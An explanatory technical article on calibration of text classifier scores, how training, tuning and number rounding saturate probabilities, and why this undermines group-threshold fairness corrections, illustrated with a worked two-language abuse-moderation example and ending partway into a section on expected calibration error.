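# Calibration of text classifier scores, and why saturated probabilities undermine threshold-based fairness corrections

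## What a classifier's score means and when it is calibrated

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, abusive and acceptable posts, or essays by students and essays by language models. Most classifiers first give each text a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the text belongs to the category of interest, called the positive class. They then compare the score with a threshold to make a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, a moderation system flags a post that scores 0.62 but not one that scores 0.48.

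A classifier's mistakes often fall more heavily on one group than on another, such as people who write in a particular language. A common remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and either gives each group its own threshold or adds a constant, called an offset, to one group's scores before the threshold applies. How well this works depends on the scores. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 70 percent of the texts with a score of 0.7 are positive. Many classifiers instead produce saturated scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 whether or not the evidence justifies such certainty.

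### From text to decision

Most classifiers compute on an unbounded scale called the log-odds, or logit. If s is the probability of the positive class, the log-odds are ln(s / (1 − s)). A probability of 0.5 gives 0, 0.9 gives 2.20, and 0.1 gives −2.20. The sigmoid function, s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts log-odds z back into a score. For several categories, the softmax converts logits into scores by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. With two categories, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits.

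The sigmoid compresses differences in log-odds more at the extremes than near zero. Increasing the log-odds from 2 to 3 raises the score from 0.88 to 0.95, while increasing them from 8 to 9 raises it from 0.99966 to 0.99988. Both steps represent the same amount of added evidence, but rounding to three decimals hides the second because both scores become 1.000.

A text counts as positive when its score is at or above the threshold. Because the sigmoid always increases, a threshold of 0.8 on the score is equivalent to a threshold of 1.39 on the log-odds, so a threshold can be set on either scale. The scale does matter for offsets, because adding 0.1 to a score has a different effect from adding 0.1 to its log-odds.

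### Where the number comes from

One source of scores is a classification head, a small extra layer added to a language model and trained on labelled texts. The head outputs a logit for each category, and a sigmoid or softmax converts the logits to scores between 0 and 1. Moderation services give their users similar output. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes two: OpenAI's Moderation API, which returns a probability for each of eleven categories such as hate and self-harm, along with yes-or-no labels, and Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, insult, threat and similar qualities.

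Softmax outputs sum to 1 even when they are wrong, so the structure of a classification head does not guarantee calibration. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) counts calibrated output as a structural advantage of these heads, but its own measurements vary with the task. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.094 on a task with five categories and 0.017 across fourteen yes-or-no labels. Most of those fourteen labels do not apply to a typical document, so easy negatives lower the second average.

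Developers can also get a score from a language model without adding a head. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so one can ask whether a text breaks a rule and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of the answer. Google's ShieldGemma team, in *ShieldGemma* (2024), trained moderation models to answer in this way and computed the score as

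(exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

where LL is the log-likelihood of a token, T is a temperature that flattens the result when it exceeds 1, and α is a constant that pulls the result towards 0.5. The team's evaluation used T = 1 and α = 0, and then the formula merely rescales two probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.2 and all other tokens 0.2 together, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Its log-odds are simply LL(Yes) − LL(No), so this too is a sigmoid output.

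The first token cannot always identify a label that is longer than one token. For example, card_arrived and card_declined share the same first token. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) arranges multi-token labels in a tree of tokens and runs the model repeatedly to follow the branches.

The developer can instead ask the model to state a number. *FlexGuard* (2026) prompts a moderation model to write a numeric risk score next to the category of harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) uses both token probabilities and stated numbers for the same diagnostic task. With one prompt, the model answers with only the number that labels the most likely diagnosis, and the score is that number's token probability. With the other, the model lists its best guesses and gives a percentage for each. Stated numbers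 are coarse, since a model that answers in multiples of ten percent can give only eleven different scores.

These routes can give different scores for the same text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 language models on questions from US census data. For models further trained to follow instructions, asking for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer substantially improved calibration but slightly reduced predictive power. So a claim that a model is calibrated means little unless we know how the score was obtained.

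### Calibration, and an example to carry along

Let Y be 1 if a text is positive and 0 if it is not. A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s.

The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent, or 53 percent of the time, so the forecasts in that band were a little too low. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it can't be judged from one day's weather or from one text that scores 0.7 and turns out to be harmless.

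Calibration is also specific to a population. Cruz and colleagues define it this way, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) likewise stresses its dependence on the distribution of the data. Scores that are calibrated for newspaper comments may be miscalibrated for private messages. The meaning of a score also depends on how the texts were labeled. The ShieldGemma team sent each text to three raters and took the majority view, so a calibrated score of 0.6 on those labels would mean that at least two of the three raters object to 60 percent of the texts with that score.

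If scores are calibrated, the best threshold can be calculated from the losses due to each type of error, without labelled data. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss F and a missed positive causes a loss M. Flagging a text with score s has an expected loss of (1 − s)F, and not flagging it has an expected loss of sM. Flagging has the lower expected loss when s is above F / (F + M). If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8. Silva Filho and colleagues note that if scores are poorly calibrated, finding the best threshold takes optimisation on labelled data.

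The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A classifier scores posts for abuse in two languages, A and B, with 1,000 posts in each. It gives only five different scores and is perfectly calibrated in both languages.

| Score | Log-odds | Posts in A | Abusive in A | Posts in B | Abusive in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 200 | 20 | 400 | 40 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 200 | 40 | 250 | 50 |
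| 0.4 | −0.41 | 200 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 200 | 120 | 150 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 200 | 180 | 100 | 90 |
| All | | 1,000 | 440 | 1,000 | 310 |

When a classifier is calibrated, the share of abusive posts at each level equals the score, so 200 posts scored 0.6 contain 120 abusive ones. Adding up the levels gives 440 abusive posts in language A and 310 in language B, which makes their base rates 44 and 31 percent.

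### The score is not the confidence

Much of the literature on calibration concerns a different number, the confidence, which is the probability of the label the classifier chose. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) uses "confidence" in this sense. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), which criticizes the field's inconsistent terminology, uses it for the probability of class 1 in two-class problems, which is the score.

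With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, the confidence c is the larger of s and 1 − s. A flagged post has s = c and an unflagged post has s = 1 − c, so a confidence of 0.95 can mean a score of 0.95 or 0.05. Software that stores the confidence and later compares it with an abuse threshold will therefore also flag the posts rated least likely to be abusive. Adding an offset to the confidence causes a less visible error. An offset of 0.05 raises the scores of flagged posts and lowers those of unflagged posts, even if it was meant to shift the whole group's scores in one direction.

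A classifier is confidence-calibrated if, among texts labelled with confidence c, a fraction c of the labels are correct. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, show that this is strictly weaker than ordinary calibration even when there are only two classes, although Silva Filho and colleagues treat the two as equivalent in that case. For example, a classifier might give 100 posts a score of 0.9, of which 80 are abusive, and another 100 posts a score of 0.1, of which none are. Every post then has a confidence of 0.9, and the label is right for 80 + 100 = 180 of the 200, or 90 percent, so the classifier is confidence-calibrated. This happens because it is too confident about the posts it flags and not confident enough about the posts it passes, and the two errors cancel. The scores are still wrong at both levels, and they imply 100 abusive posts when there are only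 80.

Correcting differences in error rates between groups requires the class probability, because the errors depend on how many posts at each score are abusive. People who have only confidences can check them separately for each predicted label. According to Resin and colleagues' hierarchy, this check is as strong as checking ordinary calibration when there are two classes.

For classifiers with more than two categories, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) ranks three notions of calibration from weakest to strongest: confidence calibration, calibration of each class separately, and joint calibration of all classes. However, calibration of each class does not always imply confidence calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a case with 40 instances that is calibrated class by class, although its predictions at 40 percent confidence are right only 35 percent of the time. Moderation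 systems that classify each kind of harm separately as present or absent can use the two-class definition for each. The ShieldGemma team takes the highest score over all harms as its overall score, but the highest of several calibrated scores is not necessarily a calibrated probability that the text does any harm.

### Ranking and sharpness

A classifier can rank texts very well even if its scores are meaningless as probabilities. The ROC curve is the usual way to show how well it ranks them. It plots the true positive rate (TPR), the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, against the false positive rate (FPR), the share of actual negatives that it flags, as the threshold varies. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting one half. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking,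 and 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance.

In the two-language example the AUC is 0.82 in A and 0.81 in B, so the classifier orders posts about equally well in both. Replace every score by its square, and 0.9 becomes 0.81 while 0.6 becomes 0.36. Calibration is gone. The order survives, and with it the whole ROC curve. (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use an AUC of another kind, which compares the confidence of correct answers with that of incorrect ones. It measures how well confidence picks out mistakes, and it is no substitute for the AUC between abusive and harmless posts.)

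It is just as easy to produce a classifier that is calibrated but useless for moderation. If every post in A gets a score of 0.44, the classifier is perfectly calibrated, because 44 percent of the posts are abusive. Cruz and colleagues point out that any constant score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated. But this classifier has an AUC of 0.5 and lacks sharpness, the spread of scores away from the base rate and towards 0 and 1. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, reflects the lack of sharpness. It is 0.164 for the original scores in A and 0.246 for the constant score, where lower is better. Both have zero calibration error, so the entire gap comes from sharpness. Forecasters therefore want the sharpest scores they can get without giving up calibration.

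How close a calibrated classifier's scores can be to 0 or 1 depends on the task. A classifier that separates Finnish paragraphs from English ones can score nearly every text above 0.99 or below 0.01 and still be calibrated. Cruz and colleagues similarly note that on question-answering benchmarks where every question has one definite answer, an accurate model must be highly confident to be calibrated. A histogram with most scores near 0 and 1 therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is miscalibrated. The same histogram gives more reason to suspect miscalibration when the task is detecting abusive language, because raters often disagree about a post.

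### What it means to treat groups equally

Apply a threshold of 0.5 to both languages. The classifier flags the posts at 0.6 and 0.9, with these results:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 400 of 1,000 (40.0%) | 250 of 1,000 (25.0%) |
| True positive rate | 300 of 440 (68.2%) | 180 of 310 (58.1%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 560 (17.9%) | 70 of 690 (10.1%) |
| Abusive share of flagged posts | 300 of 400 (75.0%) | 180 of 250 (72.0%) |

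This classifier is unfair by the standard of *statistical parity*, which requires equal rates of flagging, because it flags 40 percent of posts in one language and 25 percent in the other. A perfect classifier would also fail this standard, since it would flag 44 and 31 percent. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise this objection and propose two other criteria that a perfect classifier always meets, though this one meets neither. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates, and *equalized odds* also requires equal false positive rates.

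Hardt and colleagues had loans and college admissions in mind, where the positive class stands for something good, such as repaying a debt. Being flagged for abuse is a burden, so people who write harmless posts care about the false positive rate, which equal opportunity does not constrain. In the example, that rate is 1.8 times as high in A as in B.

A fourth criterion, *calibration within groups*, applies to the scores themselves. It requires that, in each group, a fraction s of the posts with score s be positive. The example was constructed to meet it. Calibration over all posts together does not guarantee calibration within groups. In the example, 350 posts across the two languages have a score of 0.6, and 210 of them, or 60 percent, are abusive. The total would still be 210 if 140 of the 200 posts in A and 70 of the 150 in B were abusive, but then 70 percent of the posts with that score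 would be abusive in A and 47 percent in B. Some definitions are weaker. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if it implies the same frequency of positives in both groups, whether or not that frequency equals the score.

Calibration within groups and equal error rates cannot in general both hold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove this for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They show that a score can be calibrated within groups, have the same average among each group's positives, and have the same average among each group's negatives only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. In the example, abusive posts average 0.63 in A and 0.53 in B, and harmless posts average 0.29 in A and 0.21 in B.

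The reason is arithmetic, which Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) turn into a short geometric proof in *On Fairness and Calibration*. Among n posts with a calibrated score s, n(1 − s) are harmless, and their scores total n·s(1 − s). The other ns are abusive, and their scores fall short of 1 by the same total. Since the two totals are equal at every score, they are also equal across the whole group, at 164 each in A and 145 each in B. The average score of harmless posts divided by the average shortfall of abusive posts must therefore equal the group's ratio of abusive to harmless posts, which is 440/560 in A and 310/690 in B. Two groups with different ratios cannot share both averages unless the averages are zero, which means perfect prediction.

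Chouldechova reaches a similar result for decisions at a single threshold. Write p for the base rate and PPV for the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For language A, the equation gives 0.786 × 0.333 × 0.682 = 0.179, as in the table. It follows that two groups with equal PPV and different base rates cannot also have both equal TPR and equal FPR. Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the tool's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones, and the tool's defenders replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups. These claims could both be true because the reoffending rates in the data differed, at 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white ones.

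The conflict between calibration and equal error rates is narrow, because each of these theorems requires both properties of the same output. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the decisions. They prove that some calibrated scores yield equal error rates at a threshold common to both groups, provided that the available information predicts the outcome well enough, and they construct such scores for COMPAS. This reduces accuracy, since some decisions must differ from those based on the best available scores. Group thresholds also separate scores from decisions, since they change who gets flagged without changing the scores.

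## How text classifiers come to give saturated scores

In the two-language example every score lies between 0.1 and 0.9, but real classifiers often give few scores in that range. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa, an open language model, to decide whether two database records describe the same product, song, company or research paper. On all six of their datasets the scores were either very low or very high. Scores can become this extreme during training or afterwards, when software rounds them. The cause matters for fairness corrections because only some causes preserve the ranking of the texts by score.

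### Training goes on after the labels are right

Developers usually train a classifier by minimising its cross-entropy, also called log loss. For each training text, this is minus the natural logarithm of the classifier's probability for the correct label. A positive text with log-odds z has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.127 at z = 2, 0.0067 at z = 5 and 0.000045 at z = 10, and never reaches zero. Once the log-odds of every training text are on the correct side of 0, doubling them all lowers the loss on every text and changes no decision. Further training therefore keeps moving the log-odds further from 0.

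Training can keep pushing scores towards 0 and 1 only if the classifier can separate the positive training texts from the negative ones. Suppose it can't tell ten texts apart, so it gives them all the same score s, and nine of them are positive. Their average loss is −0.9 ln s − 0.1 ln(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 0.9. Above 0.9, the added loss on the negative text outweighs the reduction on the other nine. Minimising cross-entropy therefore leads to calibrated scores as long as similar texts have to share a score. But a large model can memorise the negative text, give it a low score, and push the other nine towards 1. New texts that resemble the nine then also get scores near 1, although one in ten of them is negative.

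*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) documented the effect in the networks of its time. Late in the training of a 110-layer image classifier, the log loss on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29 to 27 percent. A developer who keeps the version with the fewest errors will therefore keep an overconfident one. Calibration tended to be worse in larger networks and in those trained with weaker penalties on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that either was the cause. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of predictions, weighted by bin size. The ECE was 8.0 percent for a classifier that sorted news articles into 20 categories and 6.6 percent for one that sorted film reviews into positive and negative.

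Those text classifiers predate the pretrained language models that developers now fine-tune. Kamsteeg and colleagues cite two studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which BERT and RoBERTa were better calibrated than Guo's networks, though still imperfectly. Their own RoBERTa classifiers had an ECE between 0.004 and 0.055. They trained each classifier for 40 passes through the data and kept the version with the best F1 on validation data. F1 combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold, so it does not measure how extreme the scores are. The calibration error was largest on company records, where F1 was also lowest, at 83 out of 100. Even 0.055 may understate the classifier's miscalibration, because about three quarters of the company pairs do not match and many of those are presumably easy to classify.

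### Tuning for instructions and preferences

When the score comes from the probabilities a language model assigns to "Yes" and "No", the model's later training also affects it. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

Cruz and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of the same models. Each model predicted whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, given ten facts about that person. The base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models' scores often lay near 0 or 1. Both versions of Llama 3 70B had an AUC of 0.86, so tuning did not improve the ranking. But the base version's average confidence was 0.07 below its accuracy, and the tuned version's was 0.22 above.

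Giving the models less evidence did not fix this. Cruz and colleagues started with only two facts, place of birth and race, and added more two at a time. Both versions of Mixtral 8x7B were less confident with fewer facts, as they should be. But across all amounts of evidence, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version and from 0.16 to 0.41 for the tuned version.

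The tuned Gemma 7B is the most extreme case. It scored everyone above the usual threshold of 0.5 and was right about only 37 percent of people. Nearly all of its usefulness was in how it ranked people. Its AUC was 0.84, higher than that of a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million people.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer evidence on which kind of tuning causes miscalibration. They tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one also trained on example answers, and one trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answer people preferred over the one they rejected. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. Training on example answers uses cross-entropy, as the original training does, but DPO does not. The comparison covers one family of models, and it measures confidence by sampling 50 answers to a question and counting how many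 agree in meaning, rather than by using the probabilities of label words. Its findings are consistent with the results for label words but don't prove what caused them.

Training with an objective other than cross-entropy could push scores towards 0 or 1. Suppose "Yes" is the right label for 60 percent of texts that look a certain way, and the model answers "Yes" to them with probability q. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.6. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. This reward pushes q towards 1 whenever "Yes" is right for more than half of such texts.

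Developers usually limit this by adding a penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Where "Yes" is right 60 percent of the time, the best log-odds are then the original ones plus 0.2/β. With β = 0.05 that adds 4, which turns a calibrated 0.6 into 0.988. The addition is 16 where "Yes" is right 90 percent of the time, and −4 where it is right 40 percent of the time. In this idealised case the scores become far too extreme but stay in the same order.

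Cross-entropy makes classifiers overconfident during training, but it protects base models against overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that if a model were 70 percent confident on questions it gets right 60 percent of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, so long training should already have made any such correction that is easy to learn. This reasoning holds for a base model, which reads an enormous amount of text and sees most of it only a few times. It need not hold for a classifier trained for 40 passes over a few thousand labelled examples, or over 321, as with the song records in the RoBERTa study.

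### Models that state a number

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number crowds the scores in a different way, onto a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to give their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most frequent numbers made up 78 to 92 percent of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68 percent of its answers, and only 79 percent of those were correct. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85 percent of those answers were correct.

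These favoured numbers seem to reflect habits of wording as much as judgement. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 60 to 100, the models' scores stayed near the top instead of spreading out. The scores still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.88. However, no threshold can separate the 68 percent of answers to which Gemini gave the same score.

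These numbers are confidences, not scores, so in a moderation model the same habits would crowd the scores at both ends.

Whether stated numbers are better calibrated than token probabilities depends on the task. Stated numbers were better calibrated for the tuned models in the census study. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports the opposite for exam questions with ten options, which the tested models answered correctly 16 to 29 percent of the time. The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities.

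The order of a model's stated confidence scores also changes easily with the way the question is asked. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares different ways of asking for confidence and finds a correlation of only 0.126 between confidence given as a whole number from 0 to 100 and the reply in a second format. If a moderation model behaved like this, rewording its prompt would rank the posts differently, and a threshold fitted under the old wording would no longer apply.

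### Number formats and rounding

A sigmoid's output is always below 1 in theory, but a computer rounds it to exactly 1 if it is closer to 1 than to the largest number below 1 that the computer can represent. That number depends on the number format. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent selects an interval between two neighbouring powers of 2, such as 1/2 to 1, and a mantissa of m bits divides that interval into 2^m equal steps.

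Between 1/2 and 1 each step is 2^−(m+1) wide, so the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2^−(m+1). A score s becomes exactly 1 if its distance from 1 is less than half a step, or 2^−(m+2). For large log-odds z this distance is 1/(1 + e^z) ≈ e^(−z), so the score becomes 1 when

z > (m + 2) ln 2.

The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, has m = 7 fraction bits, so scores round to 1 when the log-odds exceed about 9 × 0.693 = 6.2. Rounding to four decimals turns scores of 0.99995 and above into 1.0000, which corresponds to log-odds of at least ln(0.99995/0.00005) = 9.9.

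| Format | Mantissa bits | Log-odds above which the score is exactly 1 | Log-odds below which the score is exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 6.2 | −87 or lower |
| float16 | 10 | 8.3 | −17.3 |
| float32 (single precision) | 23 | 17.3 | −87 or lower |
| float64 (double precision) | 52 | 37.4 | −700 or lower |
| Four decimals | | 9.9 | −9.9 |

These limits hold if the software rounds only the final result. If it also rounds the intermediate sum 1 + e^(−z) in the same format, the limit near 1 falls by ln 2, or about 0.7.

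Floating-point formats are more precise near 0 than near 1 because they divide each interval between consecutive powers of two into the same number of steps, and the intervals shrink towards 0. In bfloat16, the step is 1/256 just below 1 but only about 0.000004 at a score of 0.0009, so the format can distinguish 0.00090 from 0.00091 but not 0.9990 from 1. As a result, the posts with the highest abuse scores tie, while those with the lowest keep their order. A two-class softmax also outputs the probability that a post is harmless, which can still differ among posts that all have an abuse score of 1. Rounding to a fixed number of decimals loses as much precision near 0 as near 1.

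Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, measured ties caused by low-precision arithmetic in models that score how well documents match a search query. Several of these models end in a sigmoid or softmax, as classifiers do. In one search, five documents that otherwise scored between 0.99914 and 0.99948 all scored exactly 1 in bfloat16. One model gave 1,000 documents an average of 444 distinct scores in bfloat16, compared with 999 in float32. On one dataset, that model's result on a common measure of ranking quality could vary by 26 points out of 100, depending only on how the software ordered tied documents. Converting the logits to float32 before the final softmax, while leaving the rest of the computation in bfloat16, reduced this range to 1.1 points, so the logits had still contained most of the order that the scores had lost.

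Bfloat16 also rounds the logits, to steps of 1/32 between 4 and 8, so some detail is lost before they are converted to scores. Even in float32, the conversion can give different logits the same score. In the table, log-odds of 18 and 19 both become exactly 1. This contradicts the argument by Yang and colleagues that two different 16-bit logits always get different float32 scores, apart from a negligible range around zero. Their inequality only sets a maximum for the difference between scores, so it doesn't show that the scores differ.

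Even in double precision, different scores can round to the same probability. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied LIRICAL, a tool that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. LIRICAL is not a text classifier, but it reports the same evidence both as an unbounded likelihood ratio and as a probability. Some likelihood ratios exceeded 10^29, and the probability of the leading diagnosis was stuck at the top of its range in 80 percent of cases. In 7 of the 939 cases, different likelihood ratios produced the same probability because double precision was too coarse to distinguish the results.

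Jiang and colleagues tested whether how far the leading diagnosis scored above the runner-up could show when to trust that diagnosis. On the likelihood-ratio scale, this margin predicted correctness better than the top score did, by 0.056 in AUC, but on the probability scale it did worse, by 0.281. Leaving out the 7 cases hardly changed the result. The main problem was that squeezing the values towards 1 had made the gaps between them uninformative, even where their order was preserved.

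### Justified certainty, and three ways to go wrong

Extreme scores were largely justified in two accurate classifiers. Guo and colleagues' classifier of Reuters news articles had an error rate of 3.0 percent and an ECE of 0.85 percent, and Kamsteeg and colleagues' classifier for matching records of research papers had an F1 near 99 and an ECE of 0.004. The low ECEs are partly a result of the low error rates, since a classifier that always assigned its predictions a probability of 1 and was wrong 3 percent of the time would have an ECE of only 3 percent. However, a group threshold can correct little in classifiers that make so few errors.

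The other cases leave many errors near 0 and 1, but differ in how they affect the order of the texts. Scores are *stretched* if they are too extreme but still rank the texts correctly. They are *tied* if texts that once had different scores now share one. The table shows both changes in the two-language example, where we stretch the scores by multiplying all log-odds by 5 and tie them by rounding the calibrated scores to whole numbers.

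| Calibrated score, and share abusive | Log-odds × 5 | Stretched score | Tied score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10.99 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −6.93 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −2.03 | 0.116 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.03 | 0.884 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10.99 | 0.99998 | 1 |

The stretched scores are badly wrong as probabilities. A score of 0.99998 implies that about one in 59,000 posts with that score is harmless, but the true figure is one in ten. The scores add up to 400 abusive posts in language A and 244 in B, but the true numbers are 440 and 310. Stretching the scores doesn't change their ranking, so the AUC is still 0.82 in A and 0.81 in B. A threshold of 0.5 also flags the same posts as before, because log-odds of 0 stay at 0 when multiplied. Dividing the log-odds by 5 would recover the original scores exactly.

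No formula can recover the order of posts whose scores are tied. That requires information from outside the scores, such as stored logits or a new run of the classifier. In language A, 600 posts now have a score of 0, of which 140 are abusive, and 400 have a score of 1, of which 300 are abusive. In language B, 750 posts have a score of 0, of which 130 are abusive, and 250 have a score of 1, of which 180 are abusive. The AUC falls to 0.75 in A and 0.74 in B. Every threshold above 0 and up to 1 flags the same posts, those with a score of 1, so the only alternatives are to flag everything or nothing.

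Stretching often creates ties because it moves scores into the range where rounding merges them. Suppose the example also had posts with a calibrated score of 0.95. Multiplying the log-odds by 5 gives 14.7 for these posts and 11.0 for the posts at 0.9. Both are above 9.9, so software that reports four decimals would print 1.0000 for both. Without the stretching, it would print 0.9500 and 0.9000.

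Another possibility is that the *order itself is wrong*, so that texts with higher scores are less likely to be positive than texts with lower ones. Confident errors alone do not prove this, since even in the calibrated example, 20 of the 200 posts in language A with a score of 0.9 are harmless. The order would be wrong if 110 of them were harmless, because only 90 would then be abusive, compared with 120 of the 200 posts with a score of 0.6. This could happen if the classifier treated a certain insult as near-proof of abuse, but speakers of A mostly used it as a joke among friends.

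Rescaling changes the scores but keeps their order, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) therefore applied temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on labelled data, to every classifier before searching for confident errors. It followed this order so that any errors it found would be systematic mistakes of the classifier rather than a result of inflated scores.

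Scores can also rank predictions well for one group and badly for another. Jiang and colleagues asked a 32-billion-parameter language model to name the most likely disease from a patient's findings, and measured its confidence by the average log-probability of the output tokens. The AUC for separating right from wrong diagnoses by confidence was 0.79 for the less rare diseases but 0.36 for the rarest, significantly below the 0.5 expected by chance. Among patients with the rarest diseases, keeping only the most confident diagnoses would have favoured the wrong ones.

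## How to detect saturated or miscalibrated scores

Stretched, tied and wrongly ordered scores need different remedies, but all three can produce a histogram with a tall bar at each end. Developers usually have to find out for themselves which of these problems they have. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no measure of calibration in any of them.

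Some of the checks below need only scores, so a developer can run them on as many texts as the classifier can process. The others also need labels, and must be run on texts that were not used in training.

### Histograms on two scales

A histogram of the scores is the quickest check for saturation. With the stretched scores from the two-language example in ten bins of equal width, 60 percent of the posts in A and 75 percent of those in B fall in the lowest or highest bin.

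A second histogram, of the log-odds, helps to tell stretched scores from tied ones. The stretched scores form five separate bars, at −11.0, −6.9, −2.0, 2.0 and 11.0. The tied scores of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so software must first move them to finite values, where they form two bars. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) moves all scores to at least 0.000001 away from 0 and 1 and records how many were that close. Without this count, a reader could mistake a bar at log-odds of 13.8 for a group of scores that had not been moved.

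Neither histogram shows whether the extreme scores are justified. Separate histograms for positive and negative texts give a first indication. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 measures and lists such a plot among the four things every evaluation should report. In language A, 20 of the 200 posts in the highest bar of the stretched scores are harmless, which is far too many for scores of 0.99998.

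### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram compares scores with observed frequencies. To draw one, a developer sorts labelled texts into bins by score and plots the share of positives in each bin against the bin's mean score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns against plotting each point at the middle of its bin. This can mislead badly when scores are saturated, because the point for a bin from 0.9 to 1 is plotted at 0.95 even if every score in the bin is 0.9999.

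The stretched scores lie above the diagonal on the left, where posts scored 0.001 are abusive 20 percent of the time, and below it on the right, where posts scored 0.884 are abusive 60 percent of the time. Many published diagrams instead plot accuracy against confidence, so overconfidence appears only as points below the diagonal, and a reader cannot tell whether the errors come from high or low scores.

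Saturation also squeezes most of the points against the left and right edges of the diagram. Plotting both axes in log-odds spreads them out again. The stretched scores then form a straight line with a slope of 0.2, while scores in the wrong order form a line that falls in at least one place.

A reliability diagram does not show how many texts lie behind each point. If a bin holds ten texts and seven are positive, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 35 to 93 percent. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) therefore prints a histogram next to each curve. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 positives and 200 negatives for a precise curve. Language B would need about 645 labelled posts to reach that minimum, and a group in which 2 percent of posts are abusive would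 need 10,000.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. For N texts sorted into bins, where bin b holds n_b texts,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |mean score in b − share of positives in b|.

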